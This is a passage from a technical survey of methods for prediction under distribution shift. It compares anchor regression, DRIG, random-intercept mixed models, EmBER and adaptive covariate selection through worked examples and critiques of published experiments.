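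An example by Rothenhäusler and colleagues has a hidden variable H and an anchor A that is −1 or 1:

X = A + H + noise

Y = X + 2H + noise.

H and the noise terms have variance 1. In a new environment, a fixed shift t replaces A.

| Predictor | Slope on X | Risk | Risk at t = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.67 | 3.22 + 0.44t² | 4.66 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 + 0.08t² | 4.28 |
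| Causal coefficient | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The causal predictor beats anchor regression only when the absolute value of t exceeds about 3.5. When the environment shifts H instead of X, the causal predictor is not even stable. In one such example, Rothenhäusler and colleagues found that least squares and anchor regression both beat the causal predictor at every size of shift.

### Anchor regression in the two-cause example

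For f = a·C2 + b·X, the mean residual in the environment with mean m is (1 − b)m, and the average of m² over the training environments is 2/3. The loss is therefore

(1 − b)²(1 + 2γ/3) + (1 − a + b)² + 1 + b².

The best a is 1 + b, which removes the second term. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

b = (1 + 2γ/3)/(2 + 2γ/3).

The class of shifts is all m with m² ≤ 2γ/3.

| γ | Weight on X | Covers \|m\| up to | m = 0 | \|m\| = 1.83 | \|m\| = 3 | \|m\| = 10 |
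|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least squares) | 0.625 | 0.82 | 1.53 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 15.59 |
| 5 | 0.813 | 1.83 | 1.70 | 1.81 | 2.01 | 5.21 |
| 13.5 | 0.909 | 3 | 1.83 | 1.86 | 1.91 | 2.66 |
| Infinite | 1 | any value | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

As γ grows, anchor regression approaches the V-REx solution, 2·C2 + X, whose risk equals that of least squares near |m| = 1.83. For |m| up to that value, both predictors have a worst-case risk of 2, while anchor regression with the intermediate value γ = 5 has a lower worst-case risk of 1.81.

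Least squares is the best single predictor for a small class of shifts, those with |m| up to 0.82. This range excludes the outer training environments because least squares minimises the average squared error over all the training environments, including one with m = 0.

### When the shift comes from a new direction

All of this assumes that only the mean of C1 changes. Suppose a new environment also has a worse instrument for measuring X, so that the noise in X has variance s instead of 1. The risk of a·C2 + b·X with a = 1 + b becomes

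(1 − b)²(1 + m²) + 1 + b²s.

| Predictor | m = 0, s = 1 | \|m\| = 3, s = 1 | m = 0, s = 4 | \|m\| = 3, s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2 | 2 | 11 | 2 | 11 |
| Least squares | 1.53 | 2.80 | 2.70 | 3.97 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 5 | 1.70 | 2.01 | 3.68 | 3.99 |
| 2·C2 + X | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The predictor that was unaffected by any change in C1 is now the most fragile when m = 0, and it does worse than least squares even at |m| = 3. Its full weight on X cancels C1 but also passes all the noise in X to the prediction. The weight on X needs to be near 1 to guard against shifts in C1 but near 0 to guard against noise in X.

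Penalties that shrink coefficients towards zero have a similar interpretation. Rothenhäusler and colleagues point out that if new environments add independent measurement error with variance up to γ to every covariate, the worst-case risk is the ordinary risk plus γ times the sum of the squared coefficients. Ridge regression, a standard penalty of this kind, minimises this quantity.

The training data cannot settle which of the two dangers matters. Subtracting the equation for X from the equation for Y gives

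Y = X + 2·C2 + (noise in Y) − (noise in X).

We could read this as a causal mechanism in which X causes Y and the environment shifts only X. That model produces exactly the same distributions in the three training environments as the true model, so more data from those environments would not help to choose between them. But if X causes Y, extra noise in X would also change Y, and the predictor 2·C2 + X would keep its risk of 2. Under the true model, its risk rises to 1 + s.

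### Using changes in variance as well as means

If some training environments do have a noisier X, a method can learn from them. Anchor regression does not take full advantage of this, because its penalty responds only to means. Shen and colleagues propose distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG), which minimises

R_0(f) + γ · average over environments e of (R_e(f) − R_0(f)),

where R_0 is the risk in the environment with the lowest risk. With γ = 0, DRIG is least squares on that environment alone. With γ = 1 it is least squares on the pooled data, and a larger γ exaggerates the differences between the environments.

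The guarantee requires a reference environment whose noise terms have the smallest mean squares in every direction. DRIG then minimises the worst-case risk over environments whose mean squares exceed the reference's by at most γ times the average excess in training. A mean square depends on both the mean and the variance, so these environments can differ from the reference in both. If only the means differ and the reference has no shift, DRIG is the same as anchor regression, as in the original two-cause example.

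Now let the noise in X have variance 2.5 in the environments with m = −1 and m = 1, and 1 in the environment with m = 0. As γ grows, anchor regression still moves towards a weight of 1 on X. DRIG gives a weight of

b = (1 + 2γ/3)/(2 + 5γ/3),

which falls towards 0.4. At γ = 5, the hardest environment in its class has m² = 3.33 and s = 6. DRIG has a risk of 3.52 there, anchor regression with the same γ has 4.24, and 2·C2 + X has 7. Pooled least squares has 3.53, almost the same as DRIG, because the two kinds of shift pull the weight on X in opposite directions and the pooled data already strike nearly the right balance.

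DRIG gains more when most of the variation is a change in variance along one direction. In an example by Shen and colleagues, Y = 2X + noise, the noise in Y is correlated with X, and the second of two environments adds to X a shift with mean 0.5 and variance 1. With γ = 5, DRIG guards against shifts in X with a mean square of up to 3.1, while anchor regression guards only up to 1.1. When the mean square is 3.1, the risk is 0.94 for DRIG, 0.99 for anchor regression, 1 for the causal predictor and 1.53 for least squares on the first environment.

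When there are many covariates, it also matters how many dimensions of shift a method can protect against. With two training environments, anchor regression can protect against shifts in at most two dimensions, while DRIG can protect against shifts in all dimensions if the second environment adds variation to every variable.

Bellot and van der Schaar extend the class beyond the training environments in another way, by including mixtures of these environments with weights that sum to 1 but may be as low as −α. With α = 2, the environment m = 0 can have weight −2 and the other two 1.5 each. The weighted average of m² is then 3, although m² never exceeds 1 in training. Their method minimises an upper bound on the worst-case risk over such mixtures. The bound contains a constant that is generally impossible to calculate, so the user cannot tell from the strength of the penalty how large a shift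 it covers.

### When the training data identify the risk only in part

Neither guarantee covers directions in which the training environments do not differ. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2024), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, ask how well any method could do in those directions. They study linear models in which the environment shifts only the covariates and a hidden variable may link the covariates to the noise in Y.

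Suppose the training environments shift X1 but never X2. A correlation between X2 and Y may then reflect a causal effect or a hidden common cause, and the data fit both explanations. If a new environment shifts X2 by t, Y changes by βt, where β is the unknown causal effect of X2 on Y. If a predictor puts weight w on X2, its prediction changes by wt, which adds (β − w)²t² to its squared error.

Without a limit on β, the worst case is infinite, so Kostin and colleagues assume a bound on the size of the causal coefficients. Say this bound leaves β anywhere between −K and K, and that t² is at most q. The worst case over both β and t then adds

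q(K + |w|)².

With K = 2 and q = 4, a shift can add at most 16 to the error of a predictor that ignores X2, but it may add 36 to the error of one that gives X2 a weight of 1.

Their general lower bound follows the same pattern. Every linear predictor has a worst-case risk of at least qK² plus the lowest worst-case risk achievable for the familiar shifts alone. The qK² term grows in proportion to q, and more training data does not reduce it. Once q passes a threshold, the best predictor gives no weight to the unfamiliar directions. For smaller q it uses them partially, because the correlation helps when nothing shifts.

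Anchor regression and least squares don't make this adjustment, and for large unfamiliar shifts their worst-case risks generally grow faster than the lower bound. If every new shift is in an unfamiliar direction, the two methods' risks grow at the same rate, so anchor regression loses its advantage over least squares.

Kostin and colleagues tested this on single-cell data, predicting the activity of each of 28 genes from the three genes most correlated with it. They trained on undisturbed cells and cells with one of those three predictor genes experimentally switched off, then tested on mixtures that included cells with a different predictor gene switched off. When the test data contained no new kind of intervention, anchor regression and DRIG did best. When at least a third of the test cells had a new intervention, both did worse than least squares, and the predictor designed for unfamiliar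 directions did best.

This is good evidence that the benefit of finite robustness depends on whether the training environments vary in the right directions. But the new method also relies on assumptions about what can shift. These assumptions hold in the alternative model of the two-cause example, in which X causes Y, but not in the true model. Since X varies between the training environments, the method would treat extra noise in X as a familiar shift and rate 2·C2 + X as robust to it.

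### Learning the directions without labels

Anchor regression and DRIG need labelled data from several environments. *Anti-causal domain generalization* (Saengkyongam, Gamella and colleagues, 2026) shows that unlabelled data can reveal the directions of shift if Y causes the covariates and the environment affects them only by adding a perturbation independent of Y. One test problem is to predict stroke volume, the amount of blood the heart pumps per beat, from the pressure wave in an artery. Each of 128 patients is an environment, and unlabelled waveforms are plentiful.

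Their first method minimises

(average squared error on labelled data) + γ · (variance of the mean prediction across environments).

The second term can be computed from the covariates alone. Differences in the covariates' means across environments must come from the perturbations, which carry no information about Y, so a good predictor's output should not depend on them. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that the resulting predictor minimises the worst-case risk when the perturbations' mean squares exceed those in the labelled data by at most γ times the variance of the environment means.

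In a simple example, two sensors measure Y, which has variance 1, each with noise of variance 1. The first sensor also has an offset that differs between patients, with variance 4, but the labelled patients have no offset. Least squares gives each sensor a weight of 1/3. With γ = 4, the first sensor's weight falls to 0.03 and the second's rises to 0.49. For a new patient with an offset of 4, the largest that this γ covers, the mean squared error falls from 2.11 to 0.49. For a patient with no offset, it rises from 0.33 to 0.47.

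A second version penalises sensitivity to changes in the covariates' covariances. It does not just compare the variance of the predictions between environments, because changes in two covariates can cancel in the training data but not in later data.

The two-cause example violates the main assumption, because the shift in C1 moves Y along with X. The method reduces the weight on X because the mean of X varies, when it should increase it. With labelled data from all three environments and γ = 5, the weight is 0.28 and the risk is 1.60 + 0.52m². At |m| = 3 the risk is 6.29, compared with 2.80 for least squares. The low weight would help if the new environment differed only in having a noisier X. The unlabelled data show that X shifts, but only labels or knowledge of the mechanism can show whether Y shifts with it.

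### Choosing the size of the class

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that if the anchor, the covariates and Y are jointly normal, setting γ = 3.84 minimises the 95th percentile of the risk across values of the anchor. If m in the two-cause example were normal with mean 0 and variance 2/3, this γ would cover |m| up to 1.6, which includes 95% of environments.

They advise against relying on this formula for real data and recommend cross-validation over whole environments:

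1. Choose a percentile of the environments' errors to minimise, such as the 90th.
2. Leave out some environments, train on the rest with several values of γ, and calculate that percentile in the environments left out.
3. Repeat with other environments left out and keep the γ with the lowest average.

On the bicycle data, with each day as an environment, γ ≈ 2 gave the lowest 90th percentile of prediction error across days, about 10% below that of least squares. The best value for the 5th percentile, which describes the easiest days, was about 0.35. The 10% gain is probably somewhat overstated, because the same held-out days were used both to choose γ and to measure the improvement.

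Cross-validation assumes that future environments will differ in much the same way as past ones. If they differ more, the selected γ will be too small. Shen and colleagues say that without data from the new environment, γ must be chosen using domain expertise. Hospital staff might know, for instance, how far the average age of their patients could plausibly drift.

The choice of γ sometimes makes no difference. If anchor regression gives the same coefficients at γ = 0 and in the limit of large γ, it gives them at every γ in between. Under a mild condition that can be tested on the data, the predictor's risk is also the same for any shift in the training directions. In the two-cause example, this happens if the data include C1, because C1 + C2 is then the best predictor at every γ. Without C1, the weight on X ranges from 0.5 to 1 depending on γ, so the choice matters.

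García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2024), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Under Hidden Confounding*, reject setting a strength in advance. They argue that unlabelled cases from the new environment can show how far the covariates have moved, so a predictor need not lose accuracy by guarding against shifts that have not occurred. Their approach requires waiting for those cases, and assumes that the hidden link between the covariates and the noise in Y stays the same.

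A more basic objection is that a worst-case guarantee covers only shifts in the assumed class. If the class has the right directions but is too small, performance declines gradually outside it. Anchor regression with γ = 5 has a guaranteed risk of at most 1.81 for |m| up to 1.83, and at |m| = 3 its risk is still only 2.01. If the class lacks the right direction, increasing γ can increase the risk, as it does when X becomes noisier. Identifying which parts of the system could change is therefore more important than finding the exact value of γ.

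## Can one predict well on average by modelling how environments differ?

A worst-case guarantee covers the least favourable environment in a class, but someone who will install one model in hundreds of hospitals may care more about its average performance across them. Slavutsky and Blei aim for good average performance. They drop the invariance assumption because the environment may affect Y directly, as when hospitals apply different diagnostic criteria. Instead, they treat the training environments as a random sample from a population and try to learn how much that population varies.

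### Splitting the average risk

Let q(Y given Φ(X)) be a forecast of Y based on a representation Φ. Its environment-average risk is

R̄(q) = average over e and x of KL( P_e(Y given x) ‖ q(Y given Φ(x)) ).

The environment e comes from the population and x comes from that environment. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra log loss from forecasting with q when the true distribution is P_e. Write P without a subscript for the distribution over the whole population of environments. We can then split the log ratio inside the KL into three parts:

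log [P_e(Y given x)/q] = log [P_e(Y given x)/P(Y given x)] + log [P(Y given x)/P(Y given Φ(x))] + log [P(Y given Φ(x))/q].

Averaging each part gives

R̄(q) = I(Y; E given X) + I(Y; X given Φ(X)) + predictor error.

The first term is the concept shift of Federici and colleagues, computed over the whole population. No choice of q or Φ can reduce it, because the forecaster sees x but not the environment. The middle term is the information about Y that Φ discards. The last term, the predictor error, is the average divergence between P(Y given Φ(X)) and q, which is positive when the chosen family of forecasts does not contain the right one.

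Since the first term is fixed, the best forecast is P(Y given x), which ERM with log loss also estimates. Ignoring the environment labels is therefore optimal on average, given enough environments and a flexible enough model. Modelling the environments can help only by giving a better estimate from limited data.

### A random intercept for each environment

Slavutsky and Blei use a model from Slavutsky, Salazar and Blei (2026), in *Neural Generalized Mixed-Effects Models*. For a continuous target with normal noise, it is

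Y = f(X) + g_e + noise, where g_e is normal with mean 0 and variance τ².

The function f is a neural network shared by all environments, and g_e is an intercept drawn once for each environment. g_e must be independent of the covariates. For a binary target, f(X) + g_e determines the probability of Y = 1 through a logistic or similar curve.

Training maximises the joint likelihood of the labels in each environment. To compute this likelihood, one multiplies the probabilities of the labels at a given value of g_e, then averages the product over the normal distribution of g_e. If an environment's labels are all higher than f predicts, that is evidence of a high intercept, so the fit can separate τ² from the ordinary noise. With binary labels the average has no closed form, so Slavutsky, Salazar and Blei rewrite it as a differential equation in one variable, which a computer can solve and differentiate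 to train the network.

Without labels from a new environment, its intercept is unknown, so one averages over the intercept's distribution. The mean of a continuous target is then f(X). For a binary target, the more likely class also depends only on f(X), but averaging moves its probability towards 50%. Suppose radiologists grade an X-ray with normal error of standard deviation 1, and the true grade is 1 above the average hospital's threshold for diagnosing pneumonia. A hospital with the average threshold diagnoses pneumonia 84% of the time. If thresholds vary between hospitals with standard deviation 1, the average over hospitals is 76%.

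### The two-cause example

The model seems at first to suit the two-cause example, where only the intercept, m/2, changes between environments. The intercept's variance over the training environments is 1/6.

But the intercept is not independent of the covariates, because X has mean m. With large environments, the random-intercept model predicts 1.5·C2 + 0.5·X in a new environment, as Invariant Subspace Decomposition does without labels. The risk of this prediction is 1.5 + m²/4, which averages 1.667 over the training means, compared with 1.625 for pooled least squares. Pooled least squares has the lower average risk because it gives X 0.125 more weight, which helps because a high X makes a high m more likely.

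If m is treated as normal with the variance of the training means, the random-intercept forecast has an environment-average risk of 0.053 (in natural logarithms). Of this, 0.040 is irreducible, 0.008 comes from information lost by the representation 1.5·C2 + 0.5·X, and 0.005 is predictor error. Pooled least squares, with the right forecast variance, has only the irreducible risk of 0.040.

Anchor regression makes the comparison clearer still. For linear predictors and n cases in every environment, fitting a random intercept is the same as anchor regression with

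γ = σ²/(σ² + nτ²),

where σ² is the noise variance within environments. This γ lies between 0 and 1, whereas protection against shifts larger than those in training requires γ above 1. As n grows, γ falls to 0, and the class of shifts covered by the guarantee shrinks to m = 0.

A standard fix, which dates back to Mundlak in 1978, is to let the random effect depend linearly on the covariates, which separates effects within groups from effects between them (*Omitted covariates bias and finite mixtures of regression models for longitudinal responses*, 2026). Here, that means adding the environment's mean of X as a covariate, with a coefficient of 0.5. Given a large batch of unlabelled cases from the new environment, this predictor is the same as Du and Xiang's matching formula.

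### When does it beat an invariant representation?

Slavutsky and Blei compare the representation Φ_RI from a random-intercept model with Φ_inv, which makes I(Y; E given Φ(X)) as small as possible. Two applications of the chain rule for mutual information give, for any Φ,

I(Y; X given Φ) = I(Y; E given Φ) + I(Y; X given E, Φ) − I(Y; E given X).

The last term does not depend on Φ. The random-intercept representation therefore loses less information exactly when

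I(Y; X given E, Φ_inv) − I(Y; X given E, Φ_RI) > I(Y; E given Φ_RI) − I(Y; E given Φ_inv).

The left side is the additional information that the invariance-seeking representation loses within environments. The right side is the additional dependence on the environment that the random-intercept representation retains. Aiming at invariance is a poor choice when the information lost exceeds the dependence removed.

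We can check the condition in the two-cause example. We use the V-REx solution as the representation meant to be invariant and again treat m as normal.

| Representation | Dependence on environment, I(Y; E given Φ) | Lost within environments, I(Y; X given E, Φ) | Lost overall, I(Y; X given Φ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2·C2 + X (V-REx) | 0.018 | 0.053 | 0.031 |
| 1.5·C2 + 0.5·X (random intercept) | 0.048 | 0 | 0.008 |
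| 1.625·C2 + 0.625·X (ERM) | 0.034 | 0.006 | 0 |

In the column headings, X stands for both covariates. The condition holds because 0.053 exceeds 0.048 − 0.018 = 0.030. But ERM loses less than either, and the condition does not include ERM. The condition is also an identity, so it restates which representation is better rather than predicting it from quantities one could measure beforehand. It also leaves out the predictor error.

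### Experiments with simulated data

Slavutsky and Blei report that their model beat ERM, IRM and V-REx in every experiment. The first is a simulation with 50 training and 50 test environments of 1,000 cases each, repeated ten times. Each environment has a value e, and

C = e + noise

S = αe + noise

Y = C + αe + noise.

The covariates are C and S. The random-intercept model came close to the lowest possible environment-average risk for every α, while the other methods fell further behind as α grew. In a second version, the environment also changes the slope on C by (1 − α)e, so the random-intercept model no longer fits exactly, but it still had the lowest risk.

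These results are puzzling, because C and S both carry information about e. If all variances are 1 and α = 1, the best predictor is (4·C + S)/3, with a squared error of 1.33. Pooled least squares finds it when there are enough environments. A random-intercept model with large environments predicts C instead, with a squared error of 2. Different variances could make C and S nearly useless for guessing e, and then both methods should predict the mean of Y almost optimally. Ignoring the environments should not put ERM far behind in either case. The gap more likely comes from how the networks were trained or from the variance attached to ERM's forecasts.

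The second experiment uses the even-and-odd version of Colored MNIST described earlier, in which the size of the colour effect, r, varies. The baseline probability of label 1 is 0.75 for even digits and 0.25 for odd ones. Slavutsky and Blei tested with r at 0.15, at 0, and with the colour effect reversed. They also ran a version in which colour has no effect given the digit. The random-intercept model came closest to the best achievable accuracy in every test environment.

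The intercept is unlikely to explain this. Even and odd digits mirror each other in this design, so the best intercept is zero in every environment. The fitted τ² should therefore be close to zero, which turns the model into ERM. Accuracy also doesn't depend on handling colour well. Whatever its colour, an even digit has label 1 with probability at least 0.55 and an odd digit with probability at most 0.45, so a classifier that uses only whether the digit is even or odd is optimal in every environment. Since each network made only one pass through the training data, the differences may mostly reflect how well each had learned to recognise digits.

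### Molecules and tissue samples

The third experiment uses real data from OGB-MolPCBA, a benchmark for predicting whether a molecule is active in a laboratory test, or assay. Each environment is a group of molecules with the same core structure. Slavutsky and Blei chose four assays with at least 1,000 training cases and at least 5% active molecules. The table gives accuracy on new groups, with the spread over repetitions.

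| Assay | ERM | IRM | V-REx | Random intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCBA-588342 | 0.810 ± 0.188 | 0.862 ± 0.070 | 0.806 ± 0.163 | 0.908 ± 0.007 |
| PCBA-686979 | 0.790 ± 0.036 | 0.721 ± 0.151 | 0.721 ± 0.158 | 0.828 ± 0.000 |
| PCBA-504332 | 0.649 ± 0.252 | 0.653 ± 0.186 | 0.663 ± 0.231 | 0.866 ± 0.000 |
| PCBA-686978 | 0.654 ± 0.204 | 0.727 ± 0.030 | 0.693 ± 0.079 | 0.771 ± 0.002 |

The random-intercept model also had the lowest log loss on all four, for example 0.319 against 0.947 for ERM on PCBA-588342. But the baselines' results vary widely. On that assay, ERM's shortfall of 0.098 is only about half its spread, which suggests that some training runs failed outright.

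The spread of 0.000 on two assays is suspiciously small. Accuracy would be identical in every repetition if the network classified every molecule as inactive. If this happened on PCBA-504332, then 13.4% of the test molecules are active, and a constant forecast of 13.4% for every molecule would have a log loss of 0.39, lower than the random-intercept model's 0.425. Comparing the model with this constant forecast would show whether the model had learned anything about the molecules.

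In Camelyon17, the task is to detect tumour tissue in microscope images, and the environments are hospitals. The random-intercept model again had the highest accuracy and the lowest log loss at the held-out hospitals. All methods used a network with two convolutional layers, and the networks in the molecular experiment were similarly small. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) lists much larger standard networks for both datasets, including the 121-layer DenseNet for Camelyon17. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a DenseNet trained by ERM was 96.6% accurate on new images from the training hospitals but 78.7% and 67.3% accurate at the two held-out ones, so a larger network alone does not prevent a loss of accuracy at new hospitals. It is not known whether a random intercept would reduce this loss. The standard split has only three training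 hospitals, which is very few for estimating a variance between hospitals.

### A cleaner test of the intercept

In *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models*, Zhang, Do and Lee (2026) use linear models to isolate what the random intercept contributes. They split the squared error at a new hospital into the error in the estimated slopes, the variation between hospitals and the remaining noise. The last two are the same for least squares and the random-intercept model, so the random intercept can reduce the error only by improving the slope estimates.

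In their simulations, where the covariates are independent of the intercepts, this benefit shrinks with more patients and grows with more covariates. With ten training hospitals and ten covariates, the random intercept reduced the error by 12.5% for 50 patients in total and by 0.7% for 1,000. With 200 patients, it reduced the error by 1.1% for three covariates and by 16.7% for 50 covariates.

Zhang and colleagues also predicted the logarithm of patients' length of stay in intensive care, training on 813 stays at ten hospitals and testing on 626 stays at 20 others. The random intercept reduced the squared error by 5%, from 0.560 to 0.532. They had chosen the test hospitals with the most unusual average stays, and they call the result a stress test rather than an estimate of the gain at a typical hospital. It is still the most convincing evidence for the method on real data, because the two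 linear models differ only in how their coefficients are estimated.

### Updating the intercept with a few labels

The random-intercept model becomes more useful once the new environment supplies some labels. In the two-cause example, subtract 1.5·C2 + 0.5·X from each of k labelled values of Y. The average remainder estimates m/2, but with few labels it is noisy. The model therefore shrinks it towards zero:

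estimated intercept = k/(k + σ²/τ²) · (average remainder).

*Gradient Boosted Mixed Models* (2025) uses the general form of this formula with regression trees in place of a linear model. Here σ² is 1.5 and τ² is 1/6, so the factor is k/(k + 9). If four labels have an average remainder of 0.5, the estimated intercept is 0.15.

Averaged over environments like the training ones, the risk with k labels is 1.5 + 1.5/(k + 9). With three labels it equals that of pooled least squares, and each further label lowers it. Without shrinkage, as in Invariant Subspace Decomposition, matching pooled least squares takes 12 labels.

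| Predictor | Average over the training means | Risk at m = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Random intercept, no labels | 1.67 | 3.75 |
| Random intercept, 4 labels | 1.62 | 2.61 |
| Same slopes, unshrunk intercept, 4 labels | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| Pooled least squares | 1.63 | 2.80 |
| 2·C2 + X | 2 | 2 |

The last column shows the drawback of shrinkage. At m = 3 the true intercept is 1.5, three times the largest in training, and the model treats most of the evidence for it as noise.

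### Letting the covariates indicate the environment

In a follow-up, *Environment-Robust Representation Learning with Empirical Bayes*, Slavutsky, Shen and colleagues (2026) allow the covariates to carry information about the environment. They assume that environments change the distribution of a hidden variable but not the mechanisms that produce X and Y from it, as in the two-cause example. Their method, EmBER, makes a prediction for each training environment and averages these predictions, weighting each environment by its probability given the new case's covariates.

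For C2 = X = 1, the predictions for the three environments in the two-cause example are 1.5, 2 and 2.5. X + C2 equals C1 plus noise, so its value of 2 makes the environment with m = 1 the most likely. The correct weights are 8%, 29% and 62%, which give a prediction of 2.27, whereas equal weights would give 2. With unlimited data, weighting the environments this way has an average risk of 1.624, practically the same as pooled least squares. Because the method averages over training environments, its implied value of m always lies between −1 and 1. Slavutsky and Blei raised a related objection to such averaging, that at best it recovers the distribution of Y for the training environments rather than for the population.

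In a simulation where the covariates only weakly indicated the environment, EmBER was 92.8% accurate, compared with 57.7% for ERM and 93.4% for the best possible predictor. When Slavutsky and colleagues replaced the learned weights with equal ones, performance fell to about ERM's level. ERM could in principle have learned the best predictor too, and with 36 training environments the baselines came much closer to EmBER. This again suggests that EmBER is better at learning from few environments.

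The gains on real data were smaller. EmBER classified quasars and stars in a new region of the sky with 92.1% accuracy, against 89.7% for ERM. For predicting sepsis in a new group of intensive-care patients, its AUROC was 0.740, compared with 0.724 for IRM and 0.692 for ERM. For detecting colorectal cancer from gut bacteria, its log loss was 0.85, which was better than ERM's 1.69 but worse than the 0.69 of a constant 50% forecast. The experiments did not include the random-intercept model, so they do not show whether EmBER is better than that model.

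### What an average can hide

A model with low average risk can still predict very poorly in some environments. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) keeps the assumption that old and new environments come from one population, but minimises a high percentile of the risk across environments instead of the mean. In the two-cause example with a normally distributed m, minimising the 95th percentile again gives anchor regression, with γ = 3.84. The table assumes that m has mean 0 and variance 2/3.

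| Predictor | Average risk | 95th percentile of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Random intercept | 1.67 | 2.14 |
| Pooled least squares | 1.63 | 1.89 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 3.84 | 1.69 | 1.78 |
| 2·C2 + X | 2 | 2 |

Anchor regression's average risk is only 0.02 higher than that of the random-intercept predictor, and its risk is much lower in the environments where prediction is hardest. The random-intercept predictor has no worst-case guarantee, because its risk of 1.5 + m²/4 grows without limit as |m| increases.

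Both the average and the percentile describe only the population that supplied the training environments. Data from ten university hospitals may give a fair estimate of how university hospitals differ, but not of how rural clinics do. The clinics' intercepts may have a different mean and variance, and the training data would not reveal this.

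## What can unlabelled data from the new environment add?

A hospital about to install a diagnostic model usually has plenty of X-rays and patient records, even if nobody there has yet checked the model's diagnoses. The traditional way to use such unlabelled data is to give more weight to training cases that resemble the hospital's patients. This corrects for a change in P(X) but leaves P(Y given X) as it was in the training data. Dharmakeerthi, Hur and Liang (2026), in *Learning When the Concept Shifts*, point out that reweighting therefore cannot fix a change in P(Y given X) caused by a hidden variable.

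A more ambitious use of unlabelled data is to work out from the covariates which shift has occurred. Methods based on the invariant matching property do this by re-estimating a regression of one covariate on others. Other methods use the covariates to decide which predictors to trust, or to estimate how the distribution of a hidden variable has changed.

### The traces of different shifts

In the two-cause example, different shifts usually change the observed covariates in different ways. The table starts from the environment with m = 0 and changes one thing at a time.

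| Shift | Mean of X | Variance of C2 | Variance of X | Covariance of C2 and X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Mean of C1 rises by 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Noise of variance 4 added to C2 | 0 | 5 | 7 | −5 |
| Noise of variance 4 added to X | 0 | 1 | 7 | −1 |

If these are the only possible shifts, a batch of unlabelled cases is enough to tell them apart. The distinction matters because X is useful only as a proxy for C1, and added noise makes it a weaker one.

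Compare the predictor C2 with the ERM solution, 1.625·C2 + 0.625·X. If the noise in X has variance s, their risks are

C2 alone: 2 + m²

C2 and X: 1 + 0.14(1 + m²) + 0.39s.

Including X reduces the risk until its noise variance, s, reaches 2.2(1 + m²), and increases the risk beyond that. This threshold is 2.2 when m = 0 and 22 when m = 3. A shift in C1 makes the proxy more valuable because C2 contains no information about that shift. Noise added to C2 doesn't affect the comparison, because both predictors give C2 the weight that cancels it out of the error.

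We can check this condition without labels, because m is the mean of X and s = Var(X) − Var(C2) − 1.

### Choosing covariates for each environment

Zuo and Wang turn this idea into a general method, environment-adaptive covariate selection (EACS), which does not need the equations. It learns from the training environments when each subset of covariates predicts well.

1. For each subset of covariates, fit one predictor to the pooled training data.
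2. Summarise the covariates in each training environment, for example by their standard deviations and correlations.
3. Measure the error of every predictor in every training environment.
4. Fit a rule, such as a small decision tree, that takes the summary and picks a subset, so that the average error of the chosen predictors is as low as possible.
5. In a new environment, calculate the summary from unlabelled cases and use the predictor that the rule picks, or a weighted average of several.

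Step 4 uses the errors of all the subsets, not just which one is best, so a near-tie between two subsets has little effect on the rule. The method doesn't require a causal graph. Someone who knows that a covariate causes Y can require every subset to include it, which helped in simulations with little data and noisy labels.

Zuo and Wang tested EACS on the two-cause example with 60 training environments of 100 cases each. A third of the environments raised the mean of C1 by up to 4. The others added noise with a standard deviation of up to 4, half of them to C2 and half to X. EACS had an average squared error of 2.11 in new environments, compared with 2.29 for always using both covariates and 3.38 for always using C2 alone.

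The rule can also increase error. With only five cases per environment and very noisy training labels, EACS had an error of 3.96, compared with 3.34 for always using both covariates. If no training environment disrupts the proxy, the method cannot learn when to drop it.

### Adjusting every coefficient instead

Dropping X is a crude response to noise. When s = 4 and m = 0, dropping X lowers the risk from 2.70 to 2, but reducing its weight from 0.625 to 0.2 lowers it to 1.80. A contextual predictor can make such adjustments, because its coefficients depend on the environment's summary. In the linear version, with covariates W and summary u, the prediction is

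a + β·W + γ·u + Wᵀ B u,

where the matrix B determines how much each coefficient changes with each part of the summary. Statisticians have long studied models like this under the name of varying-coefficient models, whose history Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) review in *Context-Adaptive Inference*.

The table compares the two methods in the simulation.

| Setting | EACS | Contextual predictor |
|---|---|---|
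| Reference | 2.11 | 1.81 |
| Five irrelevant covariates added | 2.14 | 2.35 |
| Eight irrelevant covariates added | 2.15 | 3.02 |
| Training shifts up to 2, test shifts up to 4 | 2.11 | 2.36 |
| No shifts in training | 2.42 | 3.45 |

The contextual predictor performs best in the reference setting, where it has only 12 coefficients to estimate. Adding eight irrelevant covariates raises that number to 616, and the summary then contains ten standard deviations and 45 correlations. Sixty training environments are very few for learning how predictions should depend on such a large summary. EACS fits its coefficients once, to the pooled data, so the extra covariates hardly affect it.

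Neither method gets close to the best possible average error in the reference setting, which is about 1.59 for a predictor that knows each environment's distribution. Part of the gap arises because the summary left out the covariates' means. Including the mean of X would let the contextual predictor also correct for shifts in C1.

### Bicycles, incomes and Alaska

On the bicycle data, with each day as an environment, the contextual predictor had an average squared error of 30.37, compared with 33.78 for EACS and 35.08 for least squares. The data have only four weather covariates and hundreds of training days, so the contextual predictor has few coefficients to learn and many environments to learn them from.

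Part of its advantage may come from the term γ·u rather than from adapting coefficients. This term adds the day's average weather as a predictor, which could help to identify the season. The summary also uses the whole day's weather, so anyone predicting rentals at noon would need a forecast for the afternoon.

For the census data, Zuo and Wang predicted log income, treating the 50 US states and Puerto Rico as environments. With 590 covariate columns, they could not fit a predictor for every subset, so they used a version of EACS that multiplies each covariate by a weight between 0 and 1. A neural network learned the summary. The errors were 0.6140 for EACS, 0.6134 for the contextual predictor and 0.6165 for least squares. These differences are much smaller than the standard deviation between groups of held-out states, which was about 0.02.

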